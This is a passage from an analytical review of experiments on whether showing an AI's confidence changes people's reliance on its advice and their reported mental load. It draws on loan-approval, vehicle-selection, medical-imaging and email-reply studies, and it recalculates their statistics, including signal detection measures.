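The AI had low confidence on four of the eight scored applications and high confidence on the other four. Cau and Spano included more AI mistakes than usual to see whether people would rely on the AI too much. The AI was right on three of the four low-confidence applications and two of the four high-confidence ones, so participants had more reason to follow it when it was unsure. The practice applications had the same mix, but eight rounds of feedback were probably too few for people to notice the pattern.

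### Reliance and load

Both predictions about confidence held. People followed the AI more often when its confidence was high. The estimated effect was 1.22 in log-odds, which means high confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) by about 3.4.

High confidence also lowered reported load by 0.41. Cau and Spano label this figure "log-odds" too, but load is a rating, not a yes-or-no outcome, so 0.41 must be a difference in points on the seven-point scale. Its standard error is 0.06, which gives a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.5 points. The kind of explanation people saw did not significantly change either effect.

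Cau and Spano also give results for each application. The percentages appear to be out of the 240 people who had an AI. The two rows of averages are calculated from the other rows and do not appear in the paper.

| AI's recommendation | AI confidence | AI was | Followed the AI | Decided correctly | Reported load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Low | Right | 71% | 71% | 3.8 |
| Accept | Low | Right | 56% | 56% | 3.7 |
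| Reject | Low | Right | 44% | 44% | 3.8 |
| Accept | Low | Wrong | 72% | 28% | 3.5 |
| *Average* | *Low* | *Right on 3 of 4* | *61%* | *50%* | *3.7* |
| Accept | High | Right | 90% | 90% | 3.1 |
| Reject | High | Right | 85% | 85% | 3.3 |
| Reject | High | Wrong | 73% | 27% | 3.4 |
| Accept | High | Wrong | 85% | 15% | 3.3 |
| *Average* | *High* | *Right on 2 of 4* | *84%* | *54%* | *3.3* |

The difference in load is small. All eight averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so on average people did not find any of the applications very difficult.

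Still, every low-confidence application had a higher average load (3.5 or more) than every high-confidence one (3.4 or less). A random split of these eight averages into two groups of four would separate them this completely only 2 times in 70. The results therefore support the hypothesis's first claim, that low confidence raises load, unless the low-confidence applications were harder. With only four applications at each confidence level, it is also unclear how well the result would apply to other applications.

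### Were people reasoning for themselves?

Participants were right on about 50% of the low-confidence applications, no better than chance. They would have been right on 75% if they had always followed the AI. On the high-confidence applications, they were right on about 54%, compared with 50% if they had always followed the AI.

This comparison depends on the unusual mix of applications. Had most of the low-confidence recommendations been wrong, the same reluctance to follow them would have helped. It is more informative to look at which recommendations people rejected:

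| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 21% | 28% |
| Rejected right advice | 12% | 43% |

When the AI's confidence was low, people rejected slightly more wrong advice, but their rejection of right advice rose far more. Among the low-confidence applications alone, they followed the wrong recommendation 72% of the time and the right ones 57% of the time on average. If low confidence had led people to reason well about the applications, they should have become better at rejecting wrong advice and followed the right recommendations more often than the wrong one.

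This is weak evidence that participants didn't reason for themselves, because the AI was wrong on only one low-confidence application. That mistake may also have been hard to spot, since the AI based its recommendation on the same details that participants saw. If these made a bad applicant look good, a careful reader could have made the same mistake. Most participants were also new to lending, so they may have reasoned hard and still done no better than chance.

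There is a more encouraging sign in how often people accepted the loans themselves:

| Share of people who accepted the loan | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI recommended accepting | 88% | 67% |
| When the AI recommended rejecting | 21% | 56% |
| Difference | 67 points | 11 points |

People's decisions closely matched the AI's recommendations when its confidence was high, but most people accepted the loan whatever it recommended when its confidence was low. The 11-point figure is rough, because each cell contained different applications and the AI recommended rejection on only one of the low-confidence ones. Still, the pattern suggests that people gave the AI's advice much less weight when its confidence was low.

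Participants could give the advice less weight without reasoning from the application. Someone who paid little attention to the applicant's finances and tended to accept loans when in doubt would produce the same pattern. Because of this tendency, some of the 72% who "followed" the AI's wrong recommendation to accept might have accepted that loan without the AI, and a one-stage procedure can't measure how many.

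Cau and Spano attribute the pattern of over- and underreliance to participants' uncertainty and lack of self-confidence. They do not claim to have shown that participants reasoned independently. They report that the session took 18 minutes on average, but not how long people spent on each application, so readers can't check whether people took longer when the AI was unsure.

### What the confidence scores meant

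The method used to calculate the confidence scores explains why they were not the AI's chances of being right. The method, from Shaker and Hüllermeier's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), separates uncertainty due to chance (two applicants with identical details may have different outcomes) from uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge.

The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a two-way choice runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (a coin toss). It has three steps:

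1. Average the trees' probabilities and calculate the entropy of that average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Calculate the entropy of each tree's own probability, and average the results. This is the part due to chance.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The remainder is the part due to limited knowledge.

Cau and Spano based their scores on this remainder, but they don't give the formula. Suppose they had simply subtracted it from 1. Two applicants with the same average probability of acceptance could then receive very different scores:

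| | Every tree gives 60% | Half the trees give 90%, half give 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of acceptance | 60% | 60% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Part due to chance | 0.971 | 0.675 |
| Part due to limited knowledge | 0 | 0.296 |
| Confidence score | 100% | 70% |

The forest recommends accepting both applicants and gives each recommendation a 60% chance of being right. The score is higher for the first applicant only because the trees agree with one another.

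Scores were also low in general, not only on the doubtful applications. Cau and Spano report that half of the applications in their test set scored below 44.3, and three-quarters scored below 61.6. Even if the top quarter had all scored 100, the average would have been at most about 63. If the scores had been true probabilities, the AI would have been right on at most about 63% of the test set, but it was right on about 83%.

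Anyone who took the low scores literally should have rejected every low-confidence recommendation, but participants followed 61% of them. Some may have relied on the 83% accuracy instead, while others may have ignored both numbers and approved the loan because they liked the applicant.

The other 39% of decisions could reflect either careful disagreement or a literal reading of the score. The result might have been different with a score of 60%, which would have meant that the AI was unsure but still more likely right than wrong. Some of the extra mental load may also have come from trying to understand the scores.

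### Does a difficulty rating measure effort?

Cau and Spano took their rating from research on how easy software is to use. They cite *Comparison of Three One-Question, Post-Task Usability Questionnaires* (Sauro and Dumas, 2009), in which 26 people filed and edited expense reports in two versions of an application. After each task, participants answered one of three questions. One asked them to rate the task's difficulty on a seven-point scale, and another asked how much mental effort it had taken, on a longer scale that ran from "Not at all hard to do" to beyond "Tremendously hard to do".

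Average answers to these two questions had a correlation of 0.94 across the tasks, which is some reason to think that difficulty ratings can be used to measure effort. But Sauro and Dumas asked people to repeat any task on which they had made an error, so a harder task usually required more work. In the loan experiment, a participant who found an application difficult could accept the AI's recommendation without doing more work.

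Ratings of difficulty and effort can differ when people are free to choose how hard they try. In *Metacognitive Ratings on Cognitive Tasks*, Torres and Toplak (2026) gave 80 children a set of tests and asked after each one how difficult it was and how hard they had tried. The two ratings were not correlated. Children who reported trying hard on one test tended to report trying hard on the others, while their difficulty ratings depended more on the test. The children were 8 to 12 years old and about half had ADHD, so adults judging loans might answer differently. Still, the paper cites earlier research in which difficulty ratings mainly reflected the demands of the task, and effort ratings reflected what people put into it.

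Participants in the loan experiment found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the bar charts. Yet in an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano found that counterfactual explanations were associated with lower reported mental load and more reliance on the AI when it was right. Perhaps these explanations made the decision feel easier by making the AI's answer more convincing. If so, a low load rating may mean that someone felt comfortable agreeing with the AI, and a high rating that they felt torn. The ratings would not measure how much people had thought about the applicant.

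### Need for cognition made no difference

Some people enjoy thinking hard more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano measured it with six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and divided participants at the median into a low group of 143 and a high group of 145. They expected the high group to report a lower load when given explanations, and to make more accurate decisions.

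Neither prediction held. The high group's load was only 0.08 points lower, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.47), and accuracy was about the same in both groups. Dividing people at the median can put those with similar scores in different groups, so Cau and Spano repeated the analysis with the original scores and again found no effect.

The estimate for load is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Its standard error is 0.12, so the high group's true load could plausibly have been from about 0.3 points lower to 0.2 points higher. A difference of 0.3 would not be much smaller than the effect of AI confidence.

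Cau and Spano suggest that the loan task may have been too complex for need for cognition to matter, or that the trait may not predict much about how people use AI. Two effects may also have cancelled out. People who enjoy thinking may put more effort into an application, which would make it more demanding, but they may also find that effort less unpleasant. A single question about difficulty cannot separate these effects.

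If low AI confidence prompts people to think for themselves, people who like thinking might respond more strongly. Their mental load should then rise more than other people's when the AI's confidence falls. Cau and Spano report only whether the two groups differed overall, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### What people said mattered to them

The 192 participants who saw explanations ranked three things by how important each had been to their decision: the details of the loan application, the information about the AI (its recommendation, confidence and accuracy) and the explanation. This ranking was the closest the experiment came to asking people how they had reached their decisions.

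People ranked the loan details first whether the AI's confidence was low or high, as we would expect if they were reasoning for themselves. The AI's confidence affected only how they ranked the AI information and the explanation, which tied when confidence was low. When confidence was high, the AI information ranked above the explanation.

Even this change is doubtful. When Cau and Spano divided the same rankings by need for cognition instead of confidence, both groups placed the explanation significantly above the AI information. That is hard to reconcile with the confidence analysis, in which the two tied at low confidence and the AI information ranked higher at high confidence. The loan details came first in both analyses, but the rest of the ranking differed.

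An earlier experiment on stock trading fits the hypothesis better. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues had 184 people with little or no trading experience decide whether to buy or sell shares with an AI's help. Participants ranked the price charts and the AI information equally when the AI's confidence was high, but ranked the charts first when it was low. Cau and colleagues had predicted that people would rely more on their own reading of the market data when the AI's confidence was low.

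In both experiments, however, the rankings are limited evidence of reasoning. They show which information people considered most important, not how much they thought about it. A participant who noticed a high income and immediately accepted the loan could truthfully rank the loan details first, and so could one who spent two minutes comparing the income with the repayments. People may also prefer to say they relied on the facts rather than on a machine, especially when the AI has just shown low confidence.

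A few participants described their thinking in comments at the end of the survey. One, who had seen the "if-then" rules, wrote that the explanation helped them "decide whether my evaluation of the loan application is more or less correct". This person seems to have formed a view of the applicant and used the AI to check it, which is close to what Cau and Spano mean by independent reasoning. But the comments were about the explanations in general, so it is impossible to tell whether this person reasoned that way on every application or only when the AI was unsure.

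## Does the displayed doubt raise effort, or are the doubtful cases harder?

Participants in the loan experiment rated the low-confidence applications about 0.4 points more difficult than the high-confidence ones. The displayed confidence may have caused this, but the applications also differed. Cau and Spano used the random forest's own confidence scores instead of assigning scores at random, so whatever made the trees' predictions differ for an applicant may also have made that applicant hard for people to judge.

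Suppose one loan applicant has a high income, a clean credit history and a modest request, and another has a high income, a recent default and a large request. A model will usually have higher confidence in its prediction for the first. A loan officer would find the second harder to judge even without the AI. If most low-confidence applications resemble the second, the officer's mental load will be higher on them whether or not the screen displays the AI's confidence. Case difficulty would then be a confounder, a third factor that lowers the AI's confidence and raises the officer's load, so the two would be correlated without either causing the other.

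### Are an AI's doubtful cases hard for people?

The cases an AI doubts are often harder for people too, though the match is loose. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 between language models' error rates and difficulty labels derived from people on two sets of maths problems. The models' answers also varied more between attempts on the problems that models got wrong more often, and engineers use that kind of variation to estimate confidence. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, people took longer over the kinds of dilemma that led language models to produce longer reasoning. The match was close for averages but weak for single decisions.

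*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found no clear correlation between people's uncertainty and that of the models it tested. Researchers therefore have to check in each new task whether the cases the AI doubts are also harder for people.

Researchers can't easily separate the effect of displayed doubt from the effect of difficulty by adjusting for difficulty afterwards. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) studied a network that can spend more or less time on an image, and measured each image's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. People and the network still tended to slow down on the same images after the analysis controlled for that disagreement. Some images evidently take people longer even when everyone gives the same answer, and adjusting for disagreement would miss this.

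Case difficulty may be less of a confound than usual in the loan experiment, because Cau and Spano based their confidence scores only on disagreement among the forest's trees. A low score is therefore more likely to indicate an applicant unlike those in the training data than one whose details support both approval and rejection. People may or may not find unusual applicants hard to judge.

About 48 people in the experiment judged the same eight applications without any AI, so their ratings could show whether the low-confidence applications were simply harder. If this group also rated those applications 0.4 points more difficult than the others, the displayed confidence probably didn't cause the difference. If their gap was only 0.1 points, most of the effect must have come from the AI information on the screen. Cau and Spano don't report this group's gap. They report that the effect of confidence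 on load did not vary significantly with the type of explanation, but they don't say whether that test included the group without AI. If it did, the result would count slightly against the hypothesis that displayed doubt raises effort, because people who never saw a confidence figure would have shown much the same gap.

### An experiment with random labels

Tatasciore and colleagues assigned confidence labels at random, which largely removed the link between difficulty and confidence. In their experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. They compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. Software recommended one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or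 choose the other. After every mission, they rated their workload from 1 to 10 and learned the correct answer.

The recommendation was right on 75% of missions. For 67 of the students, it came with a label saying that the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers had explained that these meant 60% and 90%, and both were accurate:

| Missions out of every 100 | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
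|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 30 | 45 |
| Advice wrong | 20 | 5 |

The study randomised the labels separately for missions with right advice and missions with wrong advice. A mission had a 40% chance of getting the lower label if its advice was right and an 80% chance if its advice was wrong, regardless of how hard the mission was. The other 64 students did the same task without labels.

People responded to the labels in every way that the hypothesis would lead one to expect:

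| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time (correct decisions only) | 11.99 s | 10.28 s |
| Reported workload (1–10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |
| Accepted right advice | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |

All four differences were statistically significant. (The article's more detailed breakdown of decision times seems to have two figures swapped, 11.76 and 10.80 seconds. Swapping them back reproduces the averages above.)

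This is better evidence than the loan experiment that displayed doubt itself raises workload, but the effect is small. The gap in workload is 0.29 points, about 3% of the scale's range, compared with about 7% in the loan experiment. Harder applications could explain the difference between the two gaps, but the questions and tasks were too different to attribute it to them.

### Better judgement or a different leaning?

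Participants rejected more wrong advice with the lower label, but also more right advice. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether they had become better at judging the advice or only more inclined to reject it. The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the person with an impression of how good it is, and that the person accepts it if the impression is above some threshold. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones make a better impression than some right ones.

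Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make. Response bias, written *c*, describes where the person puts the threshold. Researchers calculate both from the shares of right and wrong advice that the person accepts:

*d′* = *z*(right advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(right advice accepted) + *z*(wrong advice accepted)]

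Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting the advice.

Elena, the experienced loan officer who accepted 80% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, has a *d′* of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. Her colleague who rejected half of the recommendations at random has a *d′* of 0 and the same *c* as Elena. The average rates in the vehicle experiment give:

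| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| *z*(right advice accepted) | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| *z*(wrong advice accepted) | −0.64 | −0.36 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.24 | −0.49 |

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated the two measures for each person and then averaged them, which gives slightly different figures. Sensitivity was 1.87 with the lower label and 1.80 with the higher, and bias was −0.23 and −0.53. The change in bias was large and clearly significant, but the change in sensitivity was not (p = 0.29). When the software was only somewhat confident, people had to be more convinced before they accepted its advice, but they were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

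The experiment may have missed an improvement, because each person saw only ten missions on which the advice was wrong but labelled "highly confident", so the estimate of sensitivity for that label is noisy. A calculation from the reported test suggests that the lower label could plausibly have raised sensitivity by up to about 0.2. But the same participants did improve on the half of the missions where the screen also showed how the software had scored each vehicle. This fuller display raised the labelled group's sensitivity from 1.83 to 2.13 and lowered their reported workload from 4.48 to 4.17. People could therefore judge the advice better in this task, and they did so because the display made the work easier.

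These sensitivities are high for research on AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. By the formulas above, those rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer (*c* of about 0.6).

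The contrast arises partly because the two analyses count different cases. Berger and colleagues analyzed only disagreements, so they excluded cases where the person and the AI independently reached the same answer. The vehicle experiment used a one-stage procedure and counted every mission. Its *d′* measures how well people could pick the better vehicle with the software's help, which mostly reflects skill at the task.

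### Did the labels add effort or move it?

That skill matters for the second half of Cau and Spano's hypothesis, that doubt makes people reason for themselves. During 20 practice missions without advice, the students who would later see labels chose the right vehicle 82% of the time. So, much like Elena, they could do better than advice that was 60% likely to be right, but not advice that was 90% likely to be.

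Judging from the acceptance and rejection rates, participants were right on about 82% of missions with the lower label, far above the 60% they would have got by always following the software. They can't have been automatically rejecting doubtful advice either, as some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did, because they accepted 87% of the correct advice that carried this label. Most must have worked out at least some of the answers themselves.

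But they seem to have done so with the higher label as well. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident", which would be hard to do without looking at the vehicles. Their sensitivity was nearly the same under both labels, so there is little sign that the lower one led people who had been deferring to start reasoning. It probably made people who were already reasoning take somewhat longer and trust the recommendation somewhat less.

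The group without labels helps to show what happened to effort overall:

| | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time (correct decisions only) | 11.29 s | 11.07 s |
| Reported workload | 4.44 | 4.32 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.31 | −0.33 |

None of these differences was significant. Labels made people slower on doubtful missions than on confident ones, but on average these people took about as long as those who saw no labels. The labels may have led people to shift effort from confident missions to doubtful ones without increasing the total.

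On this reading, saying that high confidence relieved people is as accurate as saying that low confidence burdened them. For workload, relief even looks like the better description, since the average was 4.47 with the lower label and 4.44 without labels, but 4.18 with the higher label. The loan experiment has the same ambiguity, because a gap between high and low confidence can't show which of the two changed people's behaviour. If high confidence caused the gap, it would be misleading to say that "low confidence forces people to reason", because people would be reasoning by default and relaxing when the AI seems sure.

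The comparison is too imprecise to settle the question. It is between different people, whose ratings varied widely, and the data are compatible with the labels raising average workload by up to 0.4 points or lowering it by up to 0.6. Both limits are larger than the 0.29-point gap between the labels.

Moving effort to doubtful cases made almost no difference to decisions here, even though most of the wrong advice is in those cases. The rates above imply that people were right on about 85% of missions with labels and 84% without. Perhaps an extra 1.7 seconds was too little time to find an error that a participant had missed in the first ten seconds, or perhaps people used it to think about how to interpret the label.

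Participants may also have taken longer without doing any extra reasoning. A student might weigh the evidence until it favours one vehicle clearly enough. The recommended vehicle would start with an advantage, which would be smaller when the label reads "somewhat confident" than when it reads "highly confident". With a smaller advantage, the student would need more evidence to choose that vehicle, so the same kind of weighing would take longer. This would slow decisions and change bias without changing sensitivity, which is the pattern Tatasciore and colleagues found.

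### More wrong advice behind the lower label

Despite random assignment, the two sets of missions differed in more than their labels. Because the labels were accurate, 40% of the missions with the lower label had wrong advice, compared with 10% of those with the higher label. Wrong advice may take more effort to deal with even if nobody reads the label. A student who works out that vehicle 2 is better and sees a recommendation for vehicle 1 will probably check the figures again. The software also gave wrong advice only when it had missed or miscalculated a condition such as rain, so those missions may have been harder regardless of the advice.

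The decision times cover only correct decisions. By a rough calculation from the rates above, rejections of wrong advice made up about 36% of these with the lower label and 7% with the higher. For this difference alone to produce the 1.7-second gap, rejecting wrong advice would have to take about 6 seconds longer than accepting right advice, which seems too long when the average decision took 11 seconds. If it took 2 seconds longer, the mix of missions would explain about a third of the gap.

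The same reasoning applies to workload. Workload scores would have to be about one point higher in missions with wrong advice than in the rest to explain the whole gap of 0.29, and even the fuller display changed them by only about 0.3. So the labels themselves probably had some effect, though a smaller one than the averages suggest.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of task gives reason to take this problem seriously. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people software that was right on either 65% or 90% of missions. People with the more reliable software decided faster, even though no confidence label distinguished one mission from another. They may have learned to check less or run into fewer mistakes.

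Tatasciore and colleagues could probably separate the two explanations with the data they already have. They could compare times and workload under the two labels, using only the missions where the advice was right. They could also look at the students who saw no labels but worked through the same missions in the same orders. If those students also took longer on the missions that were labelled "somewhat confident" for the others, the label did not cause that part of the gap. The article reports neither comparison. *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) only fixes two acceptance rates that the article had printed the wrong way round.

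Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest later publication is *Transparent systems, opaque results* by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), who had reported part of the work in 2022. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a ship away from collisions using software that recommended the right turn 75% of the time. All the students got the same advice, but only half saw the software's confidence in it. The researchers deliberately tied confidence to difficulty. The software showed 75–80% confidence on easy problems and 65–69% on hard ones, where its advice was also wrong more often.

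Students followed the advice on 81% of easy problems, 73% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Across all the recommended turns, students who saw confidence figures followed 75% of the advice and those who didn't followed 72%, which was not a significant difference. Without the second group, the fall on harder problems might have looked like an effect of lower confidence figures. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the fall to feedback, from which students could learn that the software made more mistakes on hard problems. The confidence figures covered a narrow range, so a display that alternated between 60% and 90% might have had more effect.

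Harder cases can also make people rely on an AI more. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted images, first alone and then with AI advice. The more distorted the image, the more likely people were to change their answer after seeing the advice. So a researcher can't assume that harder cases always make people follow an AI less, or correct for difficulty by subtracting a standard amount. Neither this experiment nor the one with ships measured mental load, so neither can show whether the displayed confidence made people work harder.

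## What have other studies that measured load found?

The loan and vehicle experiments asked people how taxing each decision was, then compared their answers at low and high AI confidence. Four other research teams have measured load while telling people an AI's confidence, but they compared different displays rather than different confidence levels. Their results show whether information about uncertainty makes an AI more tiring to use, but not whether load rises in the cases where the AI's confidence is low.

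### Is an AI that shows doubt more tiring to use?

Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone and then used four versions of an AI, always in the same order, with ten images for each. The first version gave only a recommendation. The second added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, the third marked where the tumour seemed to be, and the fourth showed the AI's confidence in each part of that marking. After each version, clinicians rated the mental demand of the task and their stress on five-point scales.

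Adding the probabilities barely changed mental demand, which fell by 0.04 points. Judging by the reported p-value, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.28. The study therefore can't rule out a rise as large as the gap in the loan experiment, about 7% of the scale's range. The clinicians also had more practice by the time they saw the probabilities, which could have hidden a small rise.

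Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that AI confidence scores raised stress, but stress rose significantly only with the third version, which introduced the tumour markings (0.39 points, p = 0.015). When the scores first appeared, as probabilities, stress rose by 0.21 points, which was not significant.

The researchers did not ask about load after each image, but they did record trust, agreement and time. They classed an image as low-confidence if the AI's top probability was below 90%, so an image at 85% counted as low even though the AI was right only 81% of the time overall. On low-confidence images, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than on images shown without probabilities. On high-confidence images, trust, agreement and time did not differ significantly from those on images without probabilities.

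Rezaeian and colleagues interpret the extra time as more cautious, thoughtful work. The low-confidence images may also have been harder to read, as in the loan experiment. Clinicians who disagreed with the AI had to enter their own diagnosis and comments in a pop-up window. If the timer was still running, disagreeing would have made a decision take longer even when it required no extra thought.

The accuracy results appear to contain a mistake. The paper reports that high confidence lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was significant (p = 0.020) and which it attributes to overreliance. It reports that low confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.675). For both results to be right, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second. Swapping the p-values makes the estimates almost equally precise. The significant finding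 would then be that clinicians did worse on low-confidence images, which would suggest that those images were harder rather than that clinicians relied too much on the AI. If the estimates were swapped instead, high confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, not 1.5.

### Load as a route to better reliance

Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave diagnostic recommendations to 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students. One group received no information about the AI's uncertainty, another a moderate amount and a third a large amount. Both amounts "improved" cognitive load, which presumably means they lowered it, and gave people a more accurate picture of the AI.

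Jaki and colleagues treat load as one way uncertainty information affects reliance. To test for such a pathway, researchers estimate how much the information changes load (*a*) and how load relates to appropriate reliance among people who received the same information (*b*). The part of the effect that occurs through load is *a* × *b*.

If Cau and Spano are right, and the reasoning helps people judge advice, both links should be positive, with doubt raising load and higher load going with more appropriate reliance on the AI. In Jaki and colleagues' experiment, both links appear to be negative. The information lowered load, and people with lower load relied on the AI more appropriately. The product of the two links is positive either way, so a report that load "mediated" the effect could fit two opposite accounts of what people were doing.

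The evidence that load affects reliance is also weaker than the evidence that information affects load, because the researchers controlled what each group saw but not how taxing each person found it. Someone who knew more medicine would probably have found the cases easier and judged the advice better, even if load had no effect on reliance.

### Meals and emails

In *Engaging with AI*, 108 people chose which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. They answered each of 20 questions alone, again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and a third time after receiving one further kind of support. One group of 18 saw the AI's confidence next to an estimate of how likely they were to be right themselves. The other five groups each got a written explanation, labelled pictures, questions to reflect on, a chart of past performance, or a request to rate their own confidence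 and guess the AI's.

At the end, participants answered questions about "consistency and cognitive load". Average scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.69, with the confidence group highest, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.26). The score is hard to interpret because it combines the effort of processing the support with how consistent the AI seemed. The researchers had also planned the group size to detect only large effects.

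The paper also gives each kind of support an "explanation information load", which is 0.60 for the confidence figures and 1.97 for the reflective questions. This is a calculation of how much information people had to process, so it doesn't measure how hard they worked.

People's answers are better evidence of whether the confidence figures made them think again. The paper reports that the figures significantly increased "engagement", which is the share of answers that people changed. (Reported engagement averages 17.4% across the six groups for the step at which the recommendation appeared, and people changed 375 of the 2,160 answers at that step, also 17.4%.) In the confidence group, engagement was 18.3% when the recommendation appeared and 3.3% in the final phase. The second figure probably counts changes made after the confidence appeared. If so, people rarely changed their answers when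 they learned how sure the AI was.

They may still have reconsidered their answer before keeping it. But one participant commented, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level", which sounds more like thinking about the confidence figure than reasoning about the meals.

Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) at RWTH Aachen University proposed a more direct test in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. In their planned experiment, three groups totalling 150 working people would see the AI's uncertainty as numbers, as arrows or not at all. Everyone would fill in the NASA Task Load Index before and after working with the AI.

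Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people, about half of them students, to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI ranked eight prepared replies. Beside the replies, 53 participants saw uncertainty information as a decimal, such as 0.57, and the other 51 saw it as a coloured traffic light. No group worked without uncertainty information. After all ten emails, load averaged 27.3 out of 100 with numbers and 31.9 with traffic lights. The difference was not significant, though the data are compatible with traffic lights adding almost 10 points.

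Markus and colleagues had thought that the simpler display might lighten the load. They suggest that traffic lights could instead add to it by giving two replies the same colour, which leaves the choice to the user. The AI ranked the wrong reply first on two of the emails, and the results for these fit that idea:

| Score and colour of the AI's wrong first choice | Score and colour of the right reply | Chose correctly with numbers | Chose correctly with traffic lights |
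|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |

When both replies were yellow, the colours gave people no reason to prefer the AI's first choice, and more of them found the right reply than with numbers. Perhaps they went back to the email and worked it out, much as Cau and Spano would expect. But there was only one rating for all ten emails, so it can't show whether that email felt more demanding. Two emails are also too few to separate the effect of the colours from that of the emails themselves.

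The table below sets these results beside those of the loan and vehicle experiments.

| Study | Comparison | Reported load |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Probabilities or none | No significant difference |
| Jaki and colleagues | Uncertainty information or none | "Improved" (presumably lower) with information |
| *Engaging with AI* | Confidence figures or other support | No significant difference |
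| Markus and colleagues | Traffic lights or numbers | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Confidence labels or none | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Lower or higher confidence label | 0.29 points higher with the lower label (scale of 1–10) |
| Cau and Spano | Low or high confidence | 0.41 points higher with low confidence (scale of 1–7) |

The only increases in load were for low-confidence recommendations compared with high-confidence ones. Load did not rise significantly in any of the three comparisons between showing uncertainty and hiding it. Both results could hold if showing uncertainty reduces effort when the AI is confident about as much as it increases effort when the AI is not, as may have happened in the vehicle experiment. But the studies are too small to show that the two effects cancel out.

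### Does a heavier load make people defer?

Cau and Spano expect people to defer less to the AI when their mental load is higher. Other researchers have long expected the opposite, reasoning that people under strain will rely on whatever help is available.

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, measured mental workload with brain recordings (EEG) instead of ratings. They analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in 240 distorted images. For each image, participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers. They then saw the image again with the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and chose again. The researchers used the recordings from the first answer to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload.

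At low workload, people relied on the AI well. Working alone, they were slightly more accurate than the AI, and with its advice they did better than either alone. At high workload, their odds of sticking to a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice were about a tenth of what they were at low workload. Someone who resisted wrong advice 80% of the time at low workload would resist it only about 29% of the time at high workload.

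However, people did not become more willing to accept correct advice. If a heavy load simply made people defer, they should have accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were more willing to switch on difficult images but "much more erratic in judging when to do so".

Part of the drop in resistance comes from how the study measured it. The study adapted Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance to a task with four possible answers. When a person and the AI gave different wrong answers, the study counted a switch to the AI's answer as overreliance but left the case out if the person didn't switch. People's first answers are wrong more often on hard images, so these cases are more common there and the one-sided counting lowers the score.

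Suppose someone switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, whatever the image. The table shows 100 disagreements in which the AI is wrong:

| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 95 | 50 |
| Person wrong at first | 5 | 50 |
| Kept a right answer | 66.5 | 35 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 30 | 30 |
| Relative self-reliance | 66.5/96.5 = 0.69 | 35/65 = 0.54 |

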